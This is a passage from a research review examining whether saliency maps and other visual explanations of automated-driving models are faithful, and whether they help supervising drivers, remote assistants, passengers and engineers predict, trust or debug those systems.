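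Kindermans and colleagues demonstrated this kind of shift in real networks. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice can rearrange an image's saliency map without changing its classification. Adebayo and colleagues cite both as evidence that people can manipulate explanations.

Most such changes on the road would be accidental, caused by a new camera or different light. Zablocki and colleagues fear that a company might want a persuasive map. It could get one by choosing among attribution methods, baselines and metrics until the picture looked right, without tampering with anything. Shanklin and colleagues mention a similar worry in law, where the ambiguity of explanations lets a provider pick ones that are hard to contest.

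### Stories about game-playing agents

Driving models choose one action after another, so research on game-playing agents is in some ways a closer comparison than research on classifiers. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about how an agent behaves. These papers made 46 such claims, 40 of which included a proposal about what the agent had learned. Only 3 of the 46 were accompanied by any further experiment.

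Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of this kind. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a good agent often opens a tunnel through the wall. The agent's saliency map lights up at the tunnel, so people have inferred that the agent aims there. Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel sideways by changing the state of the game, which, unlike adding a grey patch, keeps the picture realistic. The bright spot did not reliably move with the tunnel.

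Atrey and colleagues studied an agent playing Amidar, a game of passages and enemies, in which the saliency map kept highlighting the displayed score. When they reset the score now and then or replaced it with random numbers, the agent played worse, but the saliency on the score hardly changed. The saliency of enemies was almost unrelated to how close they were, although the maps had suggested a link. They conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring hypotheses but can't establish them.

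The Breakout result doesn't prove that the map was unfaithful. The agent may have depended on that spot on the screen without learning a general concept like "tunnel". In that case, people misinterpreted a correct map. Researchers can run the same check in a driving simulator by moving the pedestrian, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether both the saliency and the braking follow.

### Where, but not what or why

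Even if all these problems were solved and a map proved that a speed sign had determined the car's speed, it wouldn't show whether the model had read 30 or 80, because the same red patch would appear in either case.

Motzkus and Bernhard found a less obvious case in GTRS, a planner that rates possible paths. It has separate outputs for different aspects of driving, such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. They traced which internal components influence which outputs and found that components responding to a car ahead affected every output, including the one for traffic lights. They think the model has learned that a close car in front often means a junction. A faithful map of the traffic-light output could therefore highlight the car, and most viewers would assume the model was avoiding a collision.

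These components affect the driving. Switching off three that Motzkus and Bernhard had selected raised the planner's overall score from 0.52 to 0.59. The heatmaps for single components were less reliable. In GTRS, the network's image processing can produce strong false attribution in the middle of the image, which is where people expect a driver to look when the camera faces forward.

A saliency map can't show reasons that have no location in the image. For example, a model may react to the car's speed, which isn't in the image. The traffic-light output of GTRS is highest when the scene contains no traffic light, so a heatmap has no object to highlight for its most confident judgement.

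## Do saliency maps help people predict a system and notice its errors?

Even when researchers can't settle whether a saliency map is faithful, they can still test whether it helps people predict what a system will do and notice when it has gone wrong. A supervising driver or a remote assistant has to do both. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and object detectors, because the studies of remote assistants and drivers used other kinds of display.

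### Predicting a classifier

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports an early controlled test with 64 people who had technical backgrounds. Participants looked at 14 photos. For seven they predicted whether a network would report a cat, and for the other seven whether it would report a horse. Each photo came with 12 similar examples: six that the network had got right, three in which it had missed the animal and three false alarms. Half the participants also saw a saliency map for every example, but nobody saw one for the photo they were making a prediction about.

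Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the network's outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without maps (p = .045), a gain of less than one photo in 14. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photos, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%.

The network's errors were the hardest to predict. Across all groups, participants correctly predicted 79% of its correct detections, but only 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses, where chance was 50%. They expected the network to be right 67% of the time, but it was right only 43% of the time. Some of this overestimate is excusable, because Alqaraawi and colleagues deliberately included more errors than the network would normally make.

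The maps had a much clearer effect on what people said. When participants were asked what the network was sensitive to, 84% of the features named by those with maps were ones a map can highlight, such as legs, ears and outlines, compared with 55% for those without maps. Participants without maps more often mentioned the background or colours. So participants with maps learned which parts of an animal to talk about, but this helped them only slightly in predicting what the network would do with a new picture.

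### When maps help and when they mislead

Later studies are just as mixed. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, counting only how well people performed, not how they rated the maps. Of the 47 studies that included a condition without explanations, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. The numbers add up to more than 47 because many studies found different effects for different tasks or images.

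The effect of saliency maps depended on what people had to judge. When people judged the AI, for example by predicting its output, the maps tended to help if the AI was wrong. When they judged the image with the AI's help, the maps helped only if the AI was right. A supervising driver has to judge both the road and the driving system at the same time.

Several of the reviewed studies found that maps made people more likely to agree with the AI without making them more accurate. People tend to assume that the AI is right when a map highlights something informative. In one study, this misled even medical experts into seeing disease in normal images. In a chess study, players tended to overlook important features that the map had not highlighted. A similar effect would be dangerous on the road, because a faithful map does not highlight a pedestrian whom the model has ignored. Some studies also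 found that maps slowed people down, which matters far more for a driver than for an engineer.

Müller's review excluded video, and most participants were laypeople looking at everyday photos. So the review is useful for identifying what can go wrong, but not for estimating how often it would happen in a car.

### The best-scoring maps were not the most useful

If mathematical metrics could predict which maps help people, researchers could skip most user studies. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, tested this with Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME. They randomly assigned 166 graduates in information and communication technology to one of the three methods. (The paper's methods section gives the number as 168.)

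In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three images from one class with their saliency maps. They estimated what percentage of that class the classifier labelled correctly, then predicted which of six more images it would get right. The table compares their results with two of the study's seven metrics.

| Method | Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | Wrong predictions for single images | Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | Deletion test (lower is better) | Saliency inside the object's box (higher is better) |
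|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 | 37% | 3.22 | 0.127 | 39% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 | 39% | 3.19 | 0.069 | 44% |
| LIME | 21.3 | 40% | 3.27 | 0.128 | 41% |

Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven metrics, including both in the table. Before collecting any data, Kares and colleagues predicted that people would also do best with it. But participants with Grad-CAM estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than either other group. On single images, they did significantly better than the LIME group only. The differences are small, two to three percentage points. There was also no group without maps, so the experiment can't show that any of the three methods was better than having no map.

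Trust in the classifier was almost the same in all three groups, which is reasonable because the classifier was the same. A trust questionnaire would therefore not have shown which maps gave people the most accurate idea of the classifier.

Kares and colleagues also compared classes within each method and found that, for several metrics, people did worse on the classes whose maps scored better. With Grad-CAM and LIME, for instance, people's estimates were more accurate for classes whose maps changed more when the image changed slightly, even though such maps should be harder to learn from.

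The share of saliency inside the object's box did better. This metric uses the same formula as the objectification degree, applied to the labelled object. An extra 10 percentage points inside the box was associated with an error about 1.4 points smaller for Grad-CAM and 1.8 points smaller for guided backpropagation, with no significant effect for LIME. This gives some support to object-based scores, but the analysis covered only 12 classes. It allowed for differences between participants but not for other differences between classes, so a few classes that were easy to judge for unrelated reasons could have produced the pattern.

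Müller likewise found that automated metrics of faithfulness, or of similarity to the areas people select, typically disagree with user studies. In Kares and colleagues' experiment, a developer who picked the maps that scored best on the metrics would have picked the wrong method for the participants.

### Hits and misses in street scenes

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, used tasks closer to the work of a supervisor. They asked 68 young adults to predict how YOLOv5s, a fast object detector, would behave in unusual street scenes. Participants clicked on the vehicles they thought it would detect and on anything else they thought it would mistake for a vehicle. In a second task, they saw a detected vehicle partly covered and said whether the detector's output would change.

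Between two rounds of these tasks, everyone studied 32 scenes in which coloured boxes marked the detector's hits, misses and false alarms. Half the participants could also switch to saliency maps of the same scenes.

After this training, participants were better at predicting false alarms and at judging the effect of covering part of a vehicle. They did not get better at predicting which vehicles the detector would find or miss (p = .244). The saliency maps made no detectable difference on any of these measures. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized benefit but could have missed a small one.

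Participants also stopped assuming that the detector performed much as they did, but their estimates of its performance did not become more accurate. Qi and colleagues warn that people may feel they understand such a system when they don't.

Qi and colleagues used eye tracking to explain why the maps failed to help. They turned participants' gaze into heatmaps and ran a deletion test on these, as if they were explanations of the detector. Deleting the image regions where people had looked affected the detector about as much as deleting the regions the saliency maps highlighted. Qi and colleagues suggest that people already look at the features the detector uses, so they learned nothing new from the maps. Image classifiers may rely on less obvious features, which would explain why maps have helped more in some studies of classifiers.

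This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The lack of a significant difference between the two kinds of map doesn't prove that they are equally faithful. Their scores also rose and fell together from scene to scene, but this could be because some scenes are easier to disrupt than others, whatever the tester deletes.

Misses have a simpler explanation. A detector's saliency map shows what supported a detection, and a missed vehicle has no detection to explain. Qi and colleagues had expected the maps to help less with misses for this reason. Alqaraawi and colleagues noticed the same problem in their examples, where the maps for missed animals highlighted very little.

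If Qi and colleagues are right about attention, a map that highlights exactly what people would have looked at anyway should get a high interpretability score for plausibility, but people would learn little from it.

### Remote assistants

When a vehicle asks for help, a remote assistant has to understand the scene quickly. In *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025) tested whether highlighting what the vehicle has detected makes this easier. They recruited 114 people, mostly through a local research panel, LinkedIn and acquaintances, to act as remote assistants online. Each participant watched seven simulated front-camera videos in which the vehicle met an obstacle, such as roadworks, an accident or a crowd of pedestrians, and stopped.

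One group saw the plain video. The others saw vehicles and pedestrians in boxes, filled in with solid colour, or both. Brandt and colleagues call the solid colour "saliency mapping" and argue that it shows which pixels the algorithm used. However, it only shows which pixels belong to each object, so it is a detection overlay and not an attribution map. These are the average scores on five-point scales:

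| Display | People | Understanding and predictability | Trust | Complacency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain video | 25 | 3.13 | 3.23 | 2.82 |
| Solid colour ("saliency") | 30 | 3.17 | 3.20 | 3.14 |
| Boxes | 29 | 3.18 | 3.14 | 2.75 |
| Both | 25 | 3.08 | 3.16 | 3.03 |

The displays had no significant effect on understanding (p = .408) or trust (p = .748). They also had no significant effect on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is around the vehicle and what is about to happen, in any of the seven scenarios. Complacency differed overall (p = .042) and was highest on average in the solid-colour group, but no difference between any two displays remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

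The complacency result is hard to rely on for other reasons too. The group sizes in the table total 109, not 114. According to the paper's discussion, complacency was lowest with solid colour, but the table shows the opposite. Reversing the scale doesn't resolve this, because the discussion also lists the plain video among the lowest, and the combined display would then come before the plain video. The scale also measures attitudes to monitoring, and nobody measured how closely the participants watched.

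We can learn little from the other results about whether an overlay could help an assistant catch a mistake, because the simulated detector never made one. Participants also had no decision to make, and they could see most of what mattered in the plain video. Brandt and colleagues suggest that highlighting may be more useful in bad conditions, and cite a 2025 study by Schrank and colleagues in which it improved situation awareness in fog or rain.

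In the Austin school bus incident, the assistant answered a specific question incorrectly. A study closer to that situation would show assistants some scenes in which the overlay omits or mislabels an object, and count how often they send the vehicle the wrong answer.

### Drivers who have to take over

No published study seems to have shown attribution maps to supervising drivers and measured how well they took over. *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (2025) comes closest, proposing to guide a driver's gaze before a takeover. However, its map marks where a driver should look because of a hazard, not what influenced the driving model. Simulator studies have tested other kinds of information, including spoken messages, boxes around road users and a drawing of the car's planned path. These studies can show how drivers respond to additional information, but not how they would respond to an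 attribution map.

In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019), 30 people supervised a simulated car while searching for letters on a touchscreen. The car could keep its lane and speed but couldn't steer around a stopped vehicle. Each participant drove once without messages, once with the message "Stopped vehicle ahead", and once with that message followed by either "Take control now" or "No action needed".

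| Spoken information | Trust score | Share of time looking at the road | Time before taking over | Distance from stopped car at lane change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 18% | 9.1 s | 97 m |
| Brief message | 30.6 | 12% | 8.0 s | 130 m |
| Message and instruction | 31.3 | 12.5% | 9.9 s | 85 m |

Both kinds of message raised trust and cut the time people spent watching the road by about a third. This matches what Muir and Moray saw in their simulated plant. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), another simulator study, also reports that drivers who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring.

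It is less clear that trust delayed takeover. People took over significantly later with the full messages than with the brief ones, but not significantly later than with no messages. Trust was nearly the same for both kinds of message, so it can hardly explain the gap of almost two seconds between them. A likelier reason is that people waited for "Take control now", which came about 9 seconds after the stopped car appeared.

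Petersen and colleagues count the reduced monitoring as a benefit because it freed people to work on the other task, which earned them points. At Level 2, it would be a drawback because the driver must watch the road throughout. The messages in this experiment were always correct, so relying on them was safe.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers through six "silent failures" each, in which the car did not respond properly to a hazard and gave no warning. A simulated head-up display showed boxes around detected objects, the car's planned path, both or neither. During a failure, the hazard had no box, or the planned path ran into it, so an attentive driver could have spotted the problem on the display.

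Drivers who saw the planned path rated their trust 15.5 points higher than drivers who had no display, and those who saw both displays rated it 20.8 points higher. Answers ranged from 0 to 91. All four groups had gone through the same six failures, so the displays raised trust even though the car failed just as often without them. However, a driver who can see that the car is about to hit something has more reason to feel safe than one who can't, and some of the extra trust may have been trust in the display.

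The extra trust did not visibly delay takeover. Drivers took over in time in about 85% of cases, and the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they did so or how early. Wang and colleagues also did not keep trust as a variable in their final models of takeover. But each display had only 12 drivers, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Wang and colleagues did find an indirect benefit. Drivers with displays reported better situation awareness, and better awareness went with more successful takeovers. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had caught the failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that success may have raised the ratings. The wider evidence on awareness is mixed. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) cites one study in which higher awareness did not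 always shorten takeover time, and another in which it had no significant effect on how well people took over.

Drivers who saw boxes and the planned path together trusted the car much more than drivers without a display, but they reported less awareness than those who saw only the boxes. A display chosen for how much it raises trust could therefore leave the driver less well informed.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness*, tested drivers' awareness instead of asking them to rate it. They paused a simulated drive at junctions, hid all the road users and asked 20 drivers where the cars and pedestrians had been. Drivers located 60% of the road users that the display had highlighted with boxes and 52% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .14).

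The average combines effects in opposite directions. In light traffic, highlighting helped drivers notice a pedestrian crossing the far side of the junction. In dense traffic, it made them worse at locating cars in the middle of the view. Gao and colleagues suggest that these cars were already obvious, and that the boxes only gave busy drivers more to process. With 20 drivers and many combinations of object and traffic, the individual results are uncertain. The paper doesn't report whether highlighting changed trust or takeover.

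If the pattern is real, it counts against using attribution maps as a display for drivers. These maps have to highlight whatever influenced the model, which in dense traffic will often be the car straight ahead, while a designer of warning boxes can choose to highlight a pedestrian the driver is likely to overlook.

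## Do visual explanations raise passengers' trust and acceptance?

A display that makes people watch the road less is much less harmful for a passenger in a driverless taxi than for a supervising driver, because the passenger only has to decide whether to ride. If visual explanations reassure people who would be safe anyway, they do some good even if they don't help anyone predict what the car will do.

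### The case for showing passengers something

In a survey by Schoettle and Sivak, 75% of respondents were at least slightly concerned that an automated vehicle might fail in unexpected situations (cited in Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021, *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*). If the vehicle is safer than the alternatives, people who refuse to use it are worse off. Explanations might help. In two large online studies reported in *Trusting Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2022), explanations of the risk in a scene and of the vehicle's plan reduced discomfort and increased understanding.

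A better argument is that a display lets passengers check what the car has detected. Colley and colleagues proposed colouring every road user that a vehicle's software detects, so that a passenger can see at once which ones it has missed or mislabelled. They wanted this to calibrate trust rather than simply increase it. Some evidence suggests that people do make such checks. In a 2022 study by Woide and colleagues, a bird's-eye view of detected vehicles built trust only when people could compare it with what they saw on the road, and trust suffered when the display showed vehicles that weren't there.

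This argument works better for detection overlays than for attribution maps. A passenger can look out of the window and notice a pedestrian the overlay missed. But she can't see which pedestrian made the car brake, so a wrong attribution map may look as good to her as a right one.

### Raising trust and calibrating it

Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) present *TimelyTale*, a dataset recording when passengers want explanations. They share Kuznietsov and colleagues' view that explanations should calibrate trust. Calibrated trust matters even for passengers who never drive, because someone who overtrusts a Level 4 vehicle may expect it to cope with extreme weather or use it where it shouldn't go.

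An experiment can test calibration only if the vehicle's reliability varies. Suppose researchers show people a reliable car and an unreliable one, with one of two displays or with none, and get these average trust ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 (the numbers are invented):

| Display | Reliable car | Unreliable car | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| A | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
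| B | 3.7 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Display A raises trust in both cars equally, so it doesn't help people tell them apart. Display B does, although it lowers average trust. A study that included only the reliable car would favour A.

### A real road and a hidden driver

Most studies of explanations for passengers use simulators or videos. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) instead tested explanations in real vehicles on the road, using a mixed-reality system to show them. One display showed the vehicle's perception, another showed attention, and a third combined the two. The displays appeared either constantly or only in risky situations.

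Showing passengers what the vehicle perceived improved their ratings of trust, safety, usability and their own situation awareness, without adding to their mental load. Kim and colleagues point out that this happened without any explanation of the underlying causes. The result is encouraging for detection overlays but gives little support to attribution maps, which are meant to show causes.

According to *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), the study used a "wizard experimenter". In this method, named after the Wizard of Oz, a hidden person drives while the passengers believe the car is driving itself. Since no model was driving, no condition could show what a driving model attended to, including the attention display, which sounds like a saliency map. A separate network could have produced an attention map from the same camera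 images, but that map would explain the network's output, not the car's braking.

Using a hidden driver is a sensible way to study passengers' feelings safely on a public road. *TimelyTale* cites a comparison by Pai and colleagues that found no significant difference between people's responses to real automation and to a hidden driver. But passengers in the 2023 study placed their extra trust in an automated driver that didn't exist, so the result can't show whether the displays made trust more accurate.

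The evidence on when to give explanations is conflicting. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces* reports that passengers in Kim and colleagues' road study preferred to see explanations in critical and risky situations rather than continuously, and that Shen and colleagues found a similar preference for near-crashes and emergencies. But in a 2020 study by Ha and colleagues, explaining the cause of the car's behaviour produced the most trust in low-risk scenes, while people preferred no explanation in high-risk scenes.

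### Coloured road users

The 2021 study by Colley and colleagues at Ulm University included two online experiments. In the first, 32 people watched 50-second videos of a simulated ride. Some videos highlighted road users in colour, with or without traffic signs, on either the windscreen or a tablet. The highlighting had no errors because it came from the simulation. Average trust was 5.17 when the windscreen display highlighted both road users and signs, compared with 4.29 without a display. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .051).

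In the second experiment, 41 people watched a real drive through the centre of Ulm, with and without colours added by a neural network. This time the colours flickered and were sometimes wrong. Trust was almost identical, at 3.32 with the colours and 3.31 without.

The gain may have disappeared because people could see the network's mistakes. One participant wrote that the colours showed how poor the recognition still was, and that without the colours they had trusted the system too much. But the two experiments also used different people, streets and video lengths, so the mistakes may not be the reason. On average, people who saw the colours rated the vehicle's object recognition higher, despite the flicker. They also rated their own situation awareness higher (21.02 against 16.61), though nobody tested what they had noticed.

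For *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022), the Ulm group recruited 216 people in the United States. Each watched one of eight versions of another filmed drive through Ulm. The versions covered every combination of three displays:

- **Detection** coloured pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and signs.
- **Prediction** used symbols to show whether a pedestrian was likely to cross, and arrows to show where other vehicles would go.
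- **Planning** used arrows to show the car's own path.

The table shows some of the differences between people who saw a display and people who didn't, averaged over the other two displays.

| Rating | Display | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | Planning | 3.54 | 3.11 |
| Car recognises all pedestrians (1 to 7) | Prediction | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| Car recognises all vehicles (1 to 7) | Prediction | 5.73 | 5.02 |
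| Quality of steering (1 to 7) | Prediction | 5.99 | 5.64 |
| Mental workload (1 to 20) | Prediction | 9.89 | 12.40 |

All of these differences are significant. The drop in trust is a little under half a standard deviation, although no two of the eight groups differed significantly in trust when compared directly.

The steering result is the most revealing because the car drove identically in every version. Colley and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which people judge one quality of a thing by their impression of another. Some of the predictions about pedestrians were wrong, and these errors may have led viewers to think less of the whole vehicle. If so, an impressive display could presumably make a car's driving look better than it is. A saliency map with a high plausibility score might have this effect, though the experiment didn't test one.

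Colley and colleagues interpret the higher ratings without displays as overtrust. They thought it unlikely that these ratings were already about right, because the participants were only moderately interested in automated vehicles and so probably knew little about how they work. This is weak evidence of overtrust. The participants watched a filmed drive with graphics added later, so there was no automated vehicle whose reliability their trust could exceed. The researchers drew the car's planned path themselves in video-editing software, so the fall in trust that came with it couldn't have reflected the quality of any real planner.

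The effect of showing a planned path isn't settled either. A 2024 study by Colley and colleagues found that displaying trajectories increased trust, and drivers who saw the planned path in Wang and colleagues' driving simulator trusted the car more.

The Ulm group recommends such displays for teaching the public what automated vehicles can and can't do, but doubts that manufacturers would offer them to customers, because the displays would reveal the vehicles' weaknesses. This makes commercial displays less likely to calibrate trust. A company that chose displays by customers' ratings would tend to reject the ones that made its vehicles' mistakes obvious.

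### Several days of displays

People might react differently to a display once they get used to it. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, showed 50 people six eight-minute filmed commutes, one each morning and evening for three days. Neural networks coloured the road users and signs and predicted whether pedestrians would cross. The researchers call the displays "uncertainty visualisations" because they revealed the networks' mistakes and uncertainty, though they gave no explicit confidence level.

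On a scale from 1 to 5, trust rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.92 on the third. On a scale from −3 to +3, perceived safety rose from 0.94 to 1.60. Jansen and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure to the displays increases trust and helps people form realistic expectations.

The ratings rose, but every participant saw the displays, so the experiment can't show that the displays caused the increase. Six rides without an accident might have reassured people just as well. Some participants' comments suggest that the displays limited trust. Of the 25 people who commented, 10 complained about incorrect displays. One had seen a statue marked as a person, and another noticed that the system had missed several people at a bus stop.

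Jansen and colleagues also didn't compare people's expectations with the networks' actual accuracy. They could count the mistakes in each of the six videos and check whether people rated the vehicle's detection lower after videos with more mistakes. This test would be rough, because there were only six videos and everyone watched them in the same order, but it would be closer to a test of calibration than a rising average is.

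In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used a program to adapt the displays to each person. The program proposes a design, collects the person's ratings and uses them to choose the next design. The goal is high ratings for trust, predictability, perceived safety, acceptance and visual appeal, and low ratings for mental load. The program can change 16 settings, including whether to show detected objects, pedestrian predictions and the car's planned path.

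In this online study, 74 people took simulated rides on three days. One group had no display. The others started with displays designed by experts, by the participants themselves or by the program. After the first day, the program kept adjusting some displays and left the others unchanged. In the group with continued adjustments, trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5, perceived safety rose from 1.4 to 2.2, and mental load fell from 7.3 to 4.4 out of 20.

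Over the three days as a whole, this group reported significantly more trust than the people whose displays stayed the same. But the gap in trust didn't change significantly from day to day, so some of it may have been there from the start. The gap in perceived safety did change significantly (p = .044). The three-day analysis compared only the groups with displays, so it doesn't show whether the adjusted displays were better than no display.

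Personalising a display is reasonable if the aim is a more comfortable ride, and lower mental load is good in itself. But none of the program's goals depends on how well the car drives, so it would adjust the display to raise trust even in a dangerous car. It could also hide the pedestrian predictions if people gave higher ratings without them, which is quite possible given the 2022 results.

### Explanations that reveal mistakes

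Two studies deliberately varied how accurate the explanations were. Both used verbal explanations, so they tell us about saliency maps only indirectly.

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, put 39 people in a virtual-reality simulator, where each took three automated rides of about four minutes and heard spoken explanations. On one ride the explanations were vague, such as "stopping because of the traffic sign on my lane", and hid any errors in what the car had recognised. On the other two they were specific enough to reveal errors. One of 22 explanations was wrong on one of the specific rides (about 5%), and 12 of 24 were wrong on the other (50%). The errors ranged from trivial ones, such as calling a car a van, to more worrying ones, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist or saying that a green traffic light was switched off.

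| Rating (1 to 7) | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take control | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Passengers felt significantly less safe when the explanations had 50% errors than when they had 5%, and significantly more anxious with 50% errors than on either of the other rides. Their wish to take control differed significantly only between the ride with vague explanations and the one with 50% errors. Perceived safety did not differ significantly between the vague ride and either of the others, although Omeiza and colleagues had expected vague explanations to make people feel safer.

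The vague explanations were about as reassuring as the mostly accurate specific ones. But a vague explanation such as "stopping because of the traffic sign" would be the same whether or not the car had read the light correctly, so it gives passengers no reason to feel reassured. Omeiza and colleagues suggest adapting the amount of detail to the audience, since developers and remote operators can use information about errors that may only worry passengers. That's sensible for a minor error, such as mistaking a car for a van, but somebody has to decide which errors are harmless, and the company running the service has an interest in that decision.

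Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, ran a larger experiment online with 232 people. They showed 10- to 30-second videos of simulated drives, with explanations that were spoken aloud and written on the dashboard. Each person saw nine scenarios in three versions. In the accurate version, the car correctly described what it was doing and why. In the second, only the reason was wrong, and in the third, both the action and the reason were wrong.

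Errors in the explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car, less satisfied with the explanation and more eager to take control. They also reduced confidence in the car's driving ability, even though the driving was identical in all three versions. More serious errors had larger effects. Everyone saw the same drives repeatedly with different explanations, so the errors may have stood out more than they would on a real journey. But the repetition also gave people a good chance to notice that the driving hadn't changed, which makes the lower ratings of driving ability more striking.

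The drop in confidence is a step towards calibrated trust if a car that gives wrong explanations is also more likely to drive badly, and unnecessary worry if it isn't. The researchers designed both experiments so that the car drove well even when its explanations were wrong. On a real road, the two kinds of error might be linked, because a system that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist could also misjudge where she will go next.

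These studies show that passengers can respond to mistakes they notice. Anyone looking at the road can tell when a pedestrian has been mislabelled as a cyclist, but less obvious mistakes may go unnoticed. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study in which people without expertise tended to miss errors in an AI system's explanations, and believed the system anyway.

### Trust, safety, acceptance and behaviour

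Almost all of these results come from questionnaires, and the ratings don't always agree. In the 2021 experiment with real footage, the colours had no effect on trust, but people rated them as fairly necessary (4.56 out of 7). In the 2022 study, showing the planned path lowered trust, but none of the displays significantly changed how often people said they would like to use them.

Acceptance is the least clear of the four outcomes. Jansen and colleagues conclude that acceptance of automated vehicles improved over the three days. However, their acceptance questionnaire asked about the display, and someone can like the display but still refuse to ride in the car. The questionnaire's scores for usefulness and satisfaction also didn't change significantly from day to day. The claim seems to rest mainly on rising trust and perceived safety and on written comments, which are good reasons to expect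 greater acceptance but don't measure it.

Trust ratings from online videos are also hard to interpret because trust in Lee and See's sense requires something to lose, and someone watching at home has almost nothing at stake. Kim and colleagues' road study is much better in this respect because its passengers were in real traffic.

There is even less evidence about behaviour. Omeiza and colleagues recorded eye movements and asked passengers to press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. The number of presses differed significantly between the rides, but neither measure of eye movement was significantly related to anxiety. The passengers couldn't take control, so they could only rate how much they wanted to. A more useful study would let people choose between a driverless taxi and another way home, and compare their choices when the taxi had a display and when it didn't.

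### Studies that could have tested calibration

The table lists the experiments by what drove the car and whether the displays or explanations contained errors.

| Study | What drove the car | Errors in the display or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2023 | Hidden person | Not varied |
| Colley and colleagues, 2021, first experiment | Simulation | None |
| Colley and colleagues, 2021, second experiment | Filmed drive | Present but not varied |
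| Colley and colleagues, 2022 | Filmed drive | Present but not varied |
| Jansen and colleagues, 2025 | Filmed drive | Present but not varied |
| Colley and colleagues, 2026 | Simulation | Not varied |
| Omeiza and colleagues, 2025 | Simulation | Varied |
| Kaufman and colleagues, 2024 | Simulation | Varied |

None of the eight experiments compared a car that drove well with one that drove badly, so they can't show whether explanations helped passengers trust a good car more than a bad one. Kaufman and colleagues removed three scenarios from their analysis because the driving in them wasn't perfect, which was the right decision for isolating the effect of explanation errors. Wang and colleagues' study of supervising drivers included driving failures, but it had no more reliable car for comparison.

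None of the eight showed passengers an attribution map of the model that was driving. Kim and colleagues came closest with their attention display. Omeiza and colleagues used an attribution method, a version of SHAP for decision trees, to help choose which road users the explanations mentioned. But they applied it to a separate model trained to predict the car's actions, and passengers heard only the resulting sentences.

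A direct test would need two driving models, one more reliable than the other, and three groups of passengers. One group would see the model's own saliency maps, another would see equally plausible maps unrelated to the model, such as the output of an object detector, and the third would see no maps. If the real and unrelated maps raised trust equally, the increase would be unlikely to come from information about the model. This could realistically happen, since Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones.

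## Do saliency maps help engineers find faults in driving models?

Unlike a passenger, an engineer can pause the video, draw the map for a different output, or change the scene and run the model again. A saliency map can therefore be useful to her even if it is sometimes wrong. The hardest faults to find are those in which a model drives well on familiar data for a bad reason. To fix one, she has to suspect it, guess its cause, confirm the guess and repair the model. She may not suspect it because the test scores look fine, and the cause is hard to guess because a street scene contains many things the model might be relying on.

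### A brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn to drive by copying recordings of a human driver. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both networks copy the recordings well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

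This mistake is called causal confusion, because the network treats an effect of braking as the reason for it. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses it with two probabilities. In the recordings,

P(brake | light on) ≈ 1

But if somebody switches the light on by hand, written do(light on), the human driver brakes no more often than usual:

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake)

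and this is far below 1. Testing the network on new recordings doesn't expose the fault, because a human is driving in those too, and the light still comes on at the right moments. When the network itself drives, the light can't come on until the network brakes, and the network doesn't brake until the light comes on.

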